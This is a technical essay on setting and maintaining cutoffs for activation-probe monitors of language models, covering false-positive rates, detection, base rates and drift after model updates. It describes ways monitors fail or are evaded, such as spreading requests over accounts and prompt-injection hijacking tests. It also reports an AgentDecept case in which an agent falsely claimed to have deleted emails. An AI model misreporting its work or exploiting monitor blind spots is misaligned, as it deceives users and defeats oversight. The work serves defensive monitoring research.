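But false alarms tend to cluster among certain users. Suppose 100 of the innocent users are security professionals, and the monitor flags a tenth of their transcripts. About 88 of them will have reached seven alarms by the end of the day, and precision falls to about 9%. Errors are again correlated, this time between transcripts instead of between checks. Reviewers can partly address this by clearing a professional once and remembering the decision, but that gives attackers a reason to steal cleared accounts.

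Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts so that none of them collects seven alarms. Requiring seven alarms also fails to stop a single request that does the damage by itself. Pooling suits persistent misuse, such as a long fraud campaign, and should be combined with a much higher cutoff at which one transcript is enough.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

Every calculation so far has assumed a base rate, and operators seldom know theirs. If they know the monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate, they can rearrange the formula for the flag rate:

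π = (*A* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

Suppose a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 4.95% of the chats about computer security. Then π, the share of all the computer security chats that are harmful, is 3.95/79, or 5%. The formula corrects for both the harmless chats that the monitor flagged and the harmful ones it missed.

The formula fails when harm is much rarer than false alarms. In the worked case, the monitor flags 1.00079% of transcripts, and the formula correctly estimates that 1 in 100,000 is harmful. But if the true false-positive rate is 1.01% and the operator believes it is 1%, the estimate is about 1 in 7,300, nearly 14 times too high. If the true rate is 0.99%, the estimate is negative. No operator knows a false-positive rate that precisely, especially when traffic changes from day to day.

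Reading the alarms works better, because it replaces an assumed false-positive rate with a count of real cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, reviewers could read all 5,080 alarms from one day and confirm 80. The base rate is then at least 1 in 125,000, however many cases the monitor missed. Dividing 80 by the 80% detection rate gives 100 harmful transcripts, or 1 in 100,000. If the monitor detects only 40% of live attacks, because the attacks used to test it were too easy, there are 200. A good estimate would give the confirmed minimum and a range for the total that allows for missed cases.

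To narrow that range, reviewers have to look below the cutoff, where harm is even rarer. If they read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and find no harm, they can conclude only that the rate among them is probably below 3 in 10,000, and that limit is 30 times the base rate in the worked case. They can do better by sampling more heavily just under the cutoff and weighting the results. If they read one in ten of the transcripts in a score band, they count each harmful one as ten. They will still miss most harm that scores very low, so reports from victims, or from other companies that have banned the same people, are more useful than another random sample.

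All of this requires reviewers who can recognise harm when they read it. Meehl's *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* deals with a harder case, in which researchers suspect that two kinds of people exist but have only imperfect signs to tell them apart, as when a doctor first describes a new disease by its symptoms. An operator faces the same problem with a type of misuse that nobody has defined yet. The operator has no detection rate to put into the formula, and the alarms are useful mainly as examples from which somebody could write a definition.

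## Testing what the cutoff detects

Precision depends on the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the cutoff the operator uses. To measure these rates, the operator fixes the cutoff, runs the monitor on labelled units that were not used to train the probe or choose the cutoff, and counts the alarms. The measured false-positive rate may be far from its target, so Tehabsim and colleagues report both. They also separate changes in ranking from changes in detection at the chosen cutoff.

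AUROC can't replace this count, because it involves no cutoff and gives hardly any weight to detection at very low false-positive rates. AUROC and detection at a cutoff can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals, concentrating the training on false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false positives, so choosing between the two monitors by AUROC would have meant picking the worse one for a 10% limit. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

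### Gao's four tests

Gao used the order-statistic rule to set cutoffs for four monitoring tasks, to keep false positives below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then applied the cutoffs unchanged to test data.

In the high-stakes test, the monitor has to recognise high-stakes conversations among those from McKenzie and colleagues. In the refusal test, it predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B has written anything, whether the model will refuse a request. The hijacking test comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool output, and the monitor predicts whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry them out. In the browser test, the monitor predicts before each action whether an agent working in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, will fail its task.

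These results are for monitors that read only activations. "Negative units" are those without the property in question, such as requests that the model answers.

| Test | Negative units for setting the cutoff | AUROC | 5% setting: false positives | 5% setting: detection | 10% setting: false positives | 10% setting: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
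| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Hijacking, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Hijacking, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Browser | 23 | 0.874 | No cutoff | No cutoff | No cutoff | No cutoff |

Combining activations with the visible text raised detection in the high-stakes test to 64.2% and 74.2%, but barely changed the refusal results. Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% at both settings, and no monitor did. That minimum was set for this project, and another operator might accept a lower one.

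The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. A few high-scoring harmless cases are enough to cause this. If 2% of harmless cases score above every harmful one and the rest score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.98. But for a 5% limit, the rule puts the cutoff just above the second-highest of 100 harmless scores, and that cutoff could easily miss every harmful case.

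The contrast also looks sharper than it is because the two figures use different units. The AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts tasks that the agent attempted ten times, which raises the cutoff. The last-token monitor's AUROC of 0.803 compares whole tasks, but its detection rate at the 5% setting was still only 2 in 38.

### Three different failures

The browser test failed because 23 negative units were too few to set a cutoff at either limit. More independent tasks would fix that, though they might reveal a different problem. The high-stakes test had more data, but its 69 negative units were still so few that the 5% cutoff had to be above the highest score among them. Only 1% of negative test units exceeded that cutoff, so the small sample accounts for some of the missed detections.

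In the refusal test, the main problem at the 5% setting was overlap between the scores of refused and answered requests. Removing the safety margin and aiming for 5% directly raised detection only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so about a quarter of refusals still scored below the cutoff. Collecting more answered requests can't help much, and the operator needs a better probe. The margin mattered more at the 10% setting, where removing it raised detection from 77.8% to 81.3% but brought the false-positive rate to 11.4%.

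Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data, so Gao also checked whether this overlap had inflated the refusal monitor's detection rate. On the other 762 requests, detection at the 5% setting was 70.7%, almost the same as on the full test set.

The hijacking test's 10% setting failed because the test population differed from the one used to set the cutoff. The last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the monitor that also read the text flagged 15 (20%). If the populations had been the same, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The change was mild compared with moving from a benchmark to real users, because both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark and differed only in what the user had asked for. A monitor that read only the text also flagged 20%, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to activations.

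The realised false-positive rate helps tell these failures apart. A rate far above the target suggests that the population has changed, while a rate far below it may mean a small sample forced the cutoff up. If the rate is close to the target but detection is still poor, the scores probably overlap. One monitor can have several of these failures at once, as the hijacking monitors did.

### Detection at 2% and at 1%

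Overlap often becomes visible only at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that misreport their work. The agents did everyday tasks, such as clearing an inbox, under pressures like a conflicting order or a broken tool. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

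A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected all 37 dishonest runs at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 56.8% at 2% and 18.9% at 1%. Because there were only 37 runs, the last two figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 40% to 73% and 8% to 35%, but detection clearly falls steeply as the false-positive rate is lowered.

The false-positive rates in this test are also lower than they would be for whole runs. Zhang and colleagues set them per turn but counted detection per run, and a run averages 16 turns. Detection was perfect at a 5% rate per turn, but if false alarms were independent, that rate would flag about 56% of honest 16-turn runs. A 1% rate would flag about 15%.

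Better training can improve detection at low rates. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to detect requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Earlier probes of this kind let a few high-scoring words dominate. The new method averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then trains on the mean of the eight highest windows:

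*z* = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window averages)

It also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55%. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because the paper reports its other gains that way.

This is good evidence that the new training reduces overlap. It doesn't test a cutoff fixed in advance, because the researchers found the 1% point using the same harmless conversations they tested on. The results also depended on the choice of harmless conversations. On a scale that emphasises low false-positive rates, the new probe scored 96% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats and 68% when they came from a collection of biological conversations.

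### Whether the score measures what its name says

A probe can pass all these tests and still measure something other than the property it is named after. For example, to build the dishonesty probe in *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues fed finished transcripts from Gemini agents to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on the second model's activations. The probe therefore can't be detecting the Gemini agents' intention to deceive. It may instead detect how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a contradiction between a report and the record, which could be just as useful to an operator but is a different property.

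Sensitive words often cause false alarms. To test for this, He and colleagues placed 64 words associated with biological weapons in innocent settings, such as crossword clues and typo corrections, and kept 448 prompts that a language model rated clearly innocent. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model ranked conversations less well on this set. The new probe beat the older probe it was based on by only 1.5 to 2.7 points of AUROC. The problem may persist partly because neighbouring windows overlap, so one very high-scoring word can still raise all eight windows. The new probe correctly passed a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a disease, but it wrongly flagged players of *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a virus, for asking how to win.

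Evidence also suggests that these probes respond to more than spelling. The researchers disguised the conversations with five letter ciphers that Llama couldn't read, and AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.64. They then taught the model each cipher without retraining the probe, and AUROC rose to at least 0.97. The probe must have been using the model's understanding of the text, since the original words no longer appeared. But this doesn't show that the probe can distinguish a text about Ebola from one that expresses an intention to spread it.

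A simple control is to train a second classifier that only counts words or letter sequences. *The Entanglement Wall* did this on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests. The text-only classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.98 and the activation probes 0.996 or more, so the activations seemed to add little. On closely matched pairs about the same subject, the text-only classifiers dropped to between 0.54 and 0.57, while the probes scored from 0.70 to 0.86. The probes were therefore detecting something beyond vocabulary, which only the matched pairs could show. With the same cutoffs, the probes flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs but at most 3 of 250 in a standard collection, so testing on the standard collection alone would have missed these false positives.

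To test whether a monitor applies a rule, researchers can change the rule and keep the case the same. Suppose one rule says to delete records within 90 days and another says to keep them for at least 90. Deleting them after 30 days obeys the first rule and breaks the second, and deleting them after 400 days does the reverse. A detector that uses only the case will give the same answer under both rules, so it will be right half the time.

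Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a test on this principle, and every fast detector they tried failed it, including their own activation probe. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another left detection accuracy unchanged. One detector identified the relevant clause over 90% of the time, yet its verdicts hardly changed when they swapped that clause for a permissive one. Such a monitor may be good at flagging suspicious-looking cases, but its operator shouldn't describe an alarm as a finding that somebody broke a particular rule.

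### Removing or steering the direction

Researchers also intervene on the model to see whether it uses what a probe reads. The usual method removes the probe's direction from each activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*

Here *u* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. If *x* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A large change in behaviour is supposed to show that the model needs the information, and no change is supposed to show that it doesn't.

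*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still in the model. Suppose a model stores the same fact in two numbers and the probe reads the first. Deleting that number disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second, and so can the model. In experiments on small models that tracked things like the depth of nested brackets, probes retrained after the removal recovered the original accuracy, in one case reaching 98.8% compared with 98.7% before.

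A better test is to keep removing directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Two larger, pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task after these removals, and under 3% after the random ones. Removing a single direction had made some of the same information look unimportant. Even this test can miss information that the model stores in a form no linear probe can read.

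*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual features behind a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's answers. Removing random features changed 1% of answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, while removing features in both groups changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed. This gap narrowed to 8.5% against 12.2% when the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half.

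The direction of the changes also makes it less clear whether the probe detects what its name suggests. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and didn't make the model more accurate. This result is consistent with a feature for truth, but also with a tendency to say "True".

A removal test can show that a model relies on information a probe reads, if the researchers confirm that the information is gone and compare the effect with that of random removals. Steering shows only that adding a direction can change the model's behaviour, not that the model normally uses that direction. Neither test measures the false positive rate or detection rate at a cutoff.

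A monitor can work even if what it reads doesn't cause what it predicts. A barometer helps to predict storms, although moving its needle doesn't change the weather. A failed removal test may therefore matter little for a monitor of users' requests, but it matters much more if the operator claims to be reading the model's own plans.

### What a report of a cutoff should contain

Many published figures omit information that operators need. Alfano and colleagues report that their cyber-misuse monitor detects 93.1% of harmful passages when it flags at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. They name the baseline and the target, but the detection rate is per passage and the false-alarm rate is per transcript, so an operator cannot combine them to calculate precision.

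Gao proposes that each claim about a monitor should specify eight things: what it predicts, what other information was available at that moment, how the data were kept separate, when the monitor reads the activations, the alarm unit, the rival method, how the cutoff was set, and the costs. The measured error rates then go with these. For the last-token monitor in the hijacking test, the core of such a report might look like this:

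| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What an alarm predicts | The agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool's output |
| Alarm unit | One task, attempted up to ten times |
| Baseline | 100 tasks with harmless attempts, separate from the test tasks |
| Cutoff | Just above the fifth-highest baseline score, for at most 10% false positives with 95% confidence |
| Realised false positives | 14 of 75, or 18.7% (95% interval 10.6% to 29.3%) |
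| Realised detection | 20 of 38, or 52.6% (95% interval 35.8% to 69.0%) |
| Text-only monitor, for comparison | 15 of 75 false positives and 22 of 38 detected |

Counts matter because a percentage doesn't show how many cases were tested. The last-token monitor had no false positives among 75 harmless cases at the 5% setting, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.8%. The monitor that caught none of 38 harmful cases could have an actual detection rate of up to about 9%.

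A report should also give the rates for each group of users or tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging program Slack. Both of its false alarms involved Slack, as did every attack that any of the main monitors caught. A cutoff can also fail in nearly every group. Sadhu and colleagues found that false-positive rates rose to between 77% and 94% when they used one cutoff across different domains.

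*The Entanglement Wall* reports each probe's worst false-positive rate among ten categories of request, which was 100% for four of its five main probes. It also states that each category had only seven harmless requests. The worst of ten such small groups will look bad partly by chance, so this figure is a reason to collect more examples from that category, not a good estimate of its error rate.

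Finally, researchers should report how much the result changes when they repeat the whole procedure. Gao reanalysed the hijacking data ten times, using a single attempt at each task and resetting the cutoff each time. At the 10% setting, the text-only monitor's detection rate ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%. An interval around any one result would account for random variation in the test cases but not in the small baseline used to set the cutoff.

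## Keeping the cutoff valid when traffic or the model changes

A measured false-positive rate applies to one model and one stream of traffic, and both change after launch. Developers release new versions, new kinds of users arrive, and misuse rises and falls. An operator who sees an unusual number of alarms has to work out which of these happened, because each needs a different response.

If only the base rate changes, a cutoff set on the scores of harmless texts can stay where it is. Biswas (2026) points out in *Confidently Wrong* that the false-positive and miss rates at a fixed cutoff depend only on how each kind of text scores, so a different mix of harmful and harmless texts doesn't affect them. Precision does change, and a cutoff on the probability of harm needs a correction for the new base rate.

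Changed inputs are harder to deal with. A new coding tool might bring harmless requests that score higher than most of the old baseline. Resetting the cutoff on the new harmless requests removes the extra false alarms, but it can't help if the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) trained probes on one safety benchmark and tested them on another, using models that read both images and text. A cutoff set for 5% false positives on one benchmark flagged up to 79.5% of harmless cases on another. After the cutoff was reset on the new harmless cases, the probes detected an average of only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful cases, compared with 5% for random flagging. Even a cutoff chosen with the test labels detected at most 14.8%, while probes trained on the new benchmark detected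 between 34.4% and 88.9%.

When the model changes, the same text produces different activations and so a different score, even if the probe and cutoff stay the same. To distinguish a model change from a traffic change, the operator can run a fixed set of stored prompts through the current model and compare the scores with the old ones. If the scores have changed, either the model has changed or the software around it now formats prompts differently. If the scores are the same but the live alarm rate has changed, the traffic has changed, and reviewers need to read a sample to find out whether more of it is harmful.

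### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose harmless scores form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cutoff is *T*. The false-positive rate is

*F* = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the cutoff is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and it flags 3.4%. If the update also stretches the spread to 1.2, the distance shrinks to 1.83/1.2, or about 1.53 standard deviations, and the monitor flags 6.4%.

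Now add harmful texts whose scores average 3 before the update, with the same spread of 1, and let the update move them in the same way:

| What the update does to every score | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Raises it by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Stretches it by 1.2, then raises it by 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

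AUROC stays the same because each of these changes leaves the texts in the same order. In the stretched case, moving the cutoff to 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.2, or about 3.3, restores the old false-positive and detection rates.

The same stretch and shift multiplies false alarms most at strict cutoffs. It raises a 5% false-positive rate to 17%, or 3.4 times as many false alarms, and a 0.1% rate to 1.5%, or 15 times as many. Operators of large services need the strictest cutoffs, so they face the largest proportional increase in false alarms from an update that hardly changes the model in other respects.

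### Sixteen model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with public models. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, and set each cutoff to flag 1% of other harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor, kept the probe and cutoff unchanged, and scored the same prompts again. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset, and repeated each of the 18 comparisons on 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

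In the first phase, the old model was always a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, and in most cases the new one was its chat version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons. Most updates in the second phase started from a chat model. There the rate at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

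| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
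| Last training stage of OLMo-2-7B | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |

The first row shows the largest rise in false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier is above 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that row, the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 comparisons. Detection also rose in all ten comparisons where false alarms at least doubled. This happened because scores rose for both harmful and harmless prompts while the cutoff stayed fixed, not because the monitor became better at recognising harm.

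The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model was more dangerous. It halved the detection rate but also cut false alarms by about 95%, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms might have taken it for an improvement. This was the only such case among the 18, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Prompt format or probe design, rather than the kind of update, may explain the gap between the two phases. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave chat models plain text without the formatting that marks the user's turn, which real services would include. In the second phase, both updates that doubled false alarms changed the prompt format as well as the model. When Shire and Kim read only the last token's activation instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose the layer again, neither update doubled false alarms, and one reduced the rate by at least half.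 All the models were small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters.

In a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, one layer's probe flagged 5.3% before the largest of these updates and 48.0% after it.

Training a model to be safer also seems to disturb these probes more than general training does. Shire and Kim gave copies of Mistral-7B short extra training, either on general instructions or on examples of safe answers. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general training and 21 times its target with one of the safety datasets. The latter figure had fallen to about 10 times after 100 steps. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the activation space that the probe classifies as harmful. They did only one training run for each dataset and length, so this explanation is still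 a plausible guess.

### Checking the mean and spread

The invented example used only a shift and a stretch, and Shire and Kim tested whether real updates are that simple. Their two-moment model takes the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁), and moves each old score *x* to

μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The prediction model then counts how many of the moved scores reach the cutoff. The researchers wrote down how well they expected this to work before they had any scores from the second phase. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the prediction model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. That figure overstates how well the model predicts changes, because the rate had hardly moved in 41 of the 63 cases. Among the other 22, it succeeded in 17, or 77%. A version that allowed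 only a shift in the scores succeeded in 9 of those 22, so the change in spread matters too.

The model can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts. To turn it into a check, Shire and Kim took the mean and spread from a separate set of stored harmless prompts and used the bell-curve formula to estimate the false-positive rate before and after the update. The check raises a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or at least halved. In the stretched example above, it would compare 6.4% with 1% and raise a warning.

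An alternative is to check whether the probe still ranks prompts well. Duan (2026) judged frozen probes this way in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counting a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on new examples, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least fragile.

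By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons had a problem. The researchers also compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. They called a case damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by half or more:

| Check after the update | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
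| False-positive rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts at or above the cutoff | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions, so it also reacts to changes that hardly affect the top 1%. Counting the stored prompts that reach the cutoff did about as well as the more elaborate estimate and is easier to explain. An operator also needs to know whether the probe can still tell harmful from harmless prompts, which is the question Duan asked.

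Measuring how much the model has changed inside cannot replace either check. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a common similarity scale from 0 to 1, yet the false-positive rate tripled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that in models retrained to imitate a stronger one, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC, a measure of how well they rank prompts, changed by no more than about 0.01.

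### Resetting the cutoff after an update

Moving the cutoff corrected the false-positive rate, as expected, because the scores had mostly shifted and stretched. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first phase and set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of the new scores. In each of the nine comparisons, the average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. Fresh harmless prompts from the same source worked equally well. The reset needs no new labels, only one pass of the stored prompts through the new model.

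Resetting the cutoff after a model update doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For Mistral-7B, detection was 39.6% before the update and 79.1% after it with the old cutoff. With the cutoff reset to give the intended number of false alarms, detection was 35.1%, slightly worse than before the update. In most of the other comparisons, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

The result of any single reset can also differ from those averages by chance, so an operator who wants 95% confidence should put the new cutoff just above the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores, as at launch. The stored prompts must also still resemble live traffic, and nobody should train the model or the probe on them.

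Duan proposed a different repair, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. This restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. But Shire and Kim tested two versions of this method without changing the cutoff, and the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one version and in 13 of 27 tests of the other. If an update has damaged the ranking, an operator could use such a map or retrain the probe, and then reset the cutoff.

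### What old norms do

All of this assumes that harmless traffic stays the same, but it will change over the years. IQ tests are an example of what happens to a cutoff when its baseline gets old. Publishers scale an IQ test so that its norm group averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compiled studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test, and found that they scored higher against the older norms. He estimated that the average American's score had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. This rise is now known as the Flynn effect.

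A small shift in the average greatly changes the share of people who fall below a cutoff far from it. An IQ below about 70 is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability, and on fresh norms about 2.3% of people score that low. After 20 years the average person scores 106 on the same norms, and only about 0.8% fall below 70. When the publisher issues new norms, the share nearly triples, back to 2.3%, although nobody's ability has changed. In 2003 Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci reported that American schoolchildren near the cutoff lost an average of 5.6 points when retested on a newly normed test. The age of the norms can therefore determine whether a child gets special help. It can also matter in capital cases, because the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in 2002.

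New norms for an IQ test correct the share of people below the cutoff, but they also hide the rise in scores because they reset the average to 100 in every generation. Flynn could measure the rise only because the old tests still existed and some people had taken both the old and new versions. An operator who replaces a baseline should likewise keep the old one and score the same texts against both.

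The MMPI, the personality questionnaire in Vrieze's example of base rates, had a similar problem. Its original norms came mostly from about 700 visitors to a Minnesota hospital around 1940, who were nearly all white and had typically left school after eighth grade. The norm group averages 50 on each scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and psychologists usually treated 70 as high. By the 1980s, ordinary adults averaged around 55 on many scales. If scores formed a bell curve, about 6.7% of these adults would have scored above 70 on such a scale, compared with 2.3% of the norm group.

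People's personalities may not have changed that much. Early testers let people skip questions, while later ones encouraged them to answer nearly everything, which gave them more chances to add to their scores. A monitor's operator faces the same ambiguity when a software update and a new group of users arrive together, since either could have shifted the scores.

The publisher tested 2,600 adults in seven states to set new norms for a 1989 revision, which brought the average back to 50. It also lowered the usual cutoff from 70 to 65. On a scale whose average had drifted to 55 with no change in spread, a 65 on the new norms corresponds to the same answers as a 70 on the old ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Replacing the norms and choosing the cutoff are separate decisions, and before making either, a monitor's operator can count how many transcripts would gain or lose an alarm.

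### How a rolling baseline absorbs a rise in harm

Automatic updates can keep norms from going stale. A frozen baseline stays the same until someone replaces it, while a rolling baseline adds recent traffic at regular intervals and the cutoff moves with it. Rolling baselines handle harmless changes well. If new users raise all harmless scores by 0.5, a frozen 1% cutoff produces 3.4 times as many false alarms until someone updates it, while a rolling cutoff is corrected at the next scheduled update.

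The trouble is that a rolling baseline adapts to misuse in the same way. Take the bell curves from the earlier table, with harmless scores averaging 0 and harmful ones averaging 3. A service handles 100,000 chats a day, and the harmful share rises slowly over two years. One operator keeps the original cutoff of 2.33. Another resets it each month to the 99th percentile of that month's traffic:

| Harmful chats a day | Frozen cutoff: alarms | Frozen cutoff: harmful chats caught | Rolling cutoff: alarms | Rolling cutoff: harmful chats caught |
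|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,074 | 75 | 1,000 | 74 |
| 500 | 1,370 | 375 | 1,000 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 1,740 | 750 | 1,000 | 628 |
| 2,000 | 2,480 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 909 |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 3,750 | 1,000 | 994 |

By the last row, the rolling cutoff has climbed to about 3.85 and the detection rate has dropped from 74% to 20%. No single monthly step was large, and the alarm count stayed the same. The monitor now misses about 4,000 harmful chats a day, but reviewers might conclude that it had improved because 99% of its alarms are now real.

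Shire and Kim saw the same effect in real scores when they used live traffic to carry a cutoff across a model update. They found the cutoff's rank among 1,000 unlabelled prompts scored by the old model, then set the new cutoff at the same rank among prompts scored by the new model. When 1% of prompts were harmful in both samples, the false-positive rate stayed close to its target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% around the time of the update, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the detection rate was only 20.5% to 22.9% on one dataset and about 32% on the other. With 25% of prompts harmful, the detection rate was below 7% in every case.

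### A vetted reference set and an absolute check

As a compromise, the operator can keep a frozen reference set of harmless texts and replace it on a schedule, with reviewers reading every text in each set. This keeps most of the benefit of a rolling baseline, and harmful texts can enter the baseline only if reviewers miss them. Anyone who can add texts to the reference set can also move the cutoff, so the operator should restrict who can edit it.

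Reviewers overlook things, so the operator also needs a check that doesn't depend on the baseline. One such check is to store a set of known harmful transcripts and require the monitor to flag a minimum number of them. Suppose the operator in the example had kept 200 harmful transcripts that scored like those in live traffic. The original cutoff would flag about 150 of them, and the final rolling cutoff only about 40. Requiring every new cutoff to flag at least, say, 140 would have stopped the drift early. The set covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already found, so the operator should add new cases as reviewers confirm them.

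When harm is very rare, an increase in it can be too small to detect from the alarm count, even with a frozen cutoff. In the service with 10 million transcripts a day, 100 of them harmful, doubling the number of harmful transcripts would add 80 alarms to about 100,000, but the total already varies by around 300 from day to day by chance. Reviewers who read a fixed random share of the alarms would see confirmed cases double, though with so few cases they might need weeks to be sure.

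For more common kinds of misuse, a running total can detect a slow rise sooner than daily counts. A standard version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the number of alarms in the latest 1,000 chats and *k* is a little above the usual number. Suppose 10 alarms are normal and *k* is 12. In ordinary times the total keeps falling back to zero. If the average rises to 15, the total grows by about 3 with each batch and reaches a limit of 30 after ten batches. This works only if *k* stays fixed. An operator who keeps raising *k* to match recent traffic will never see the total build up.

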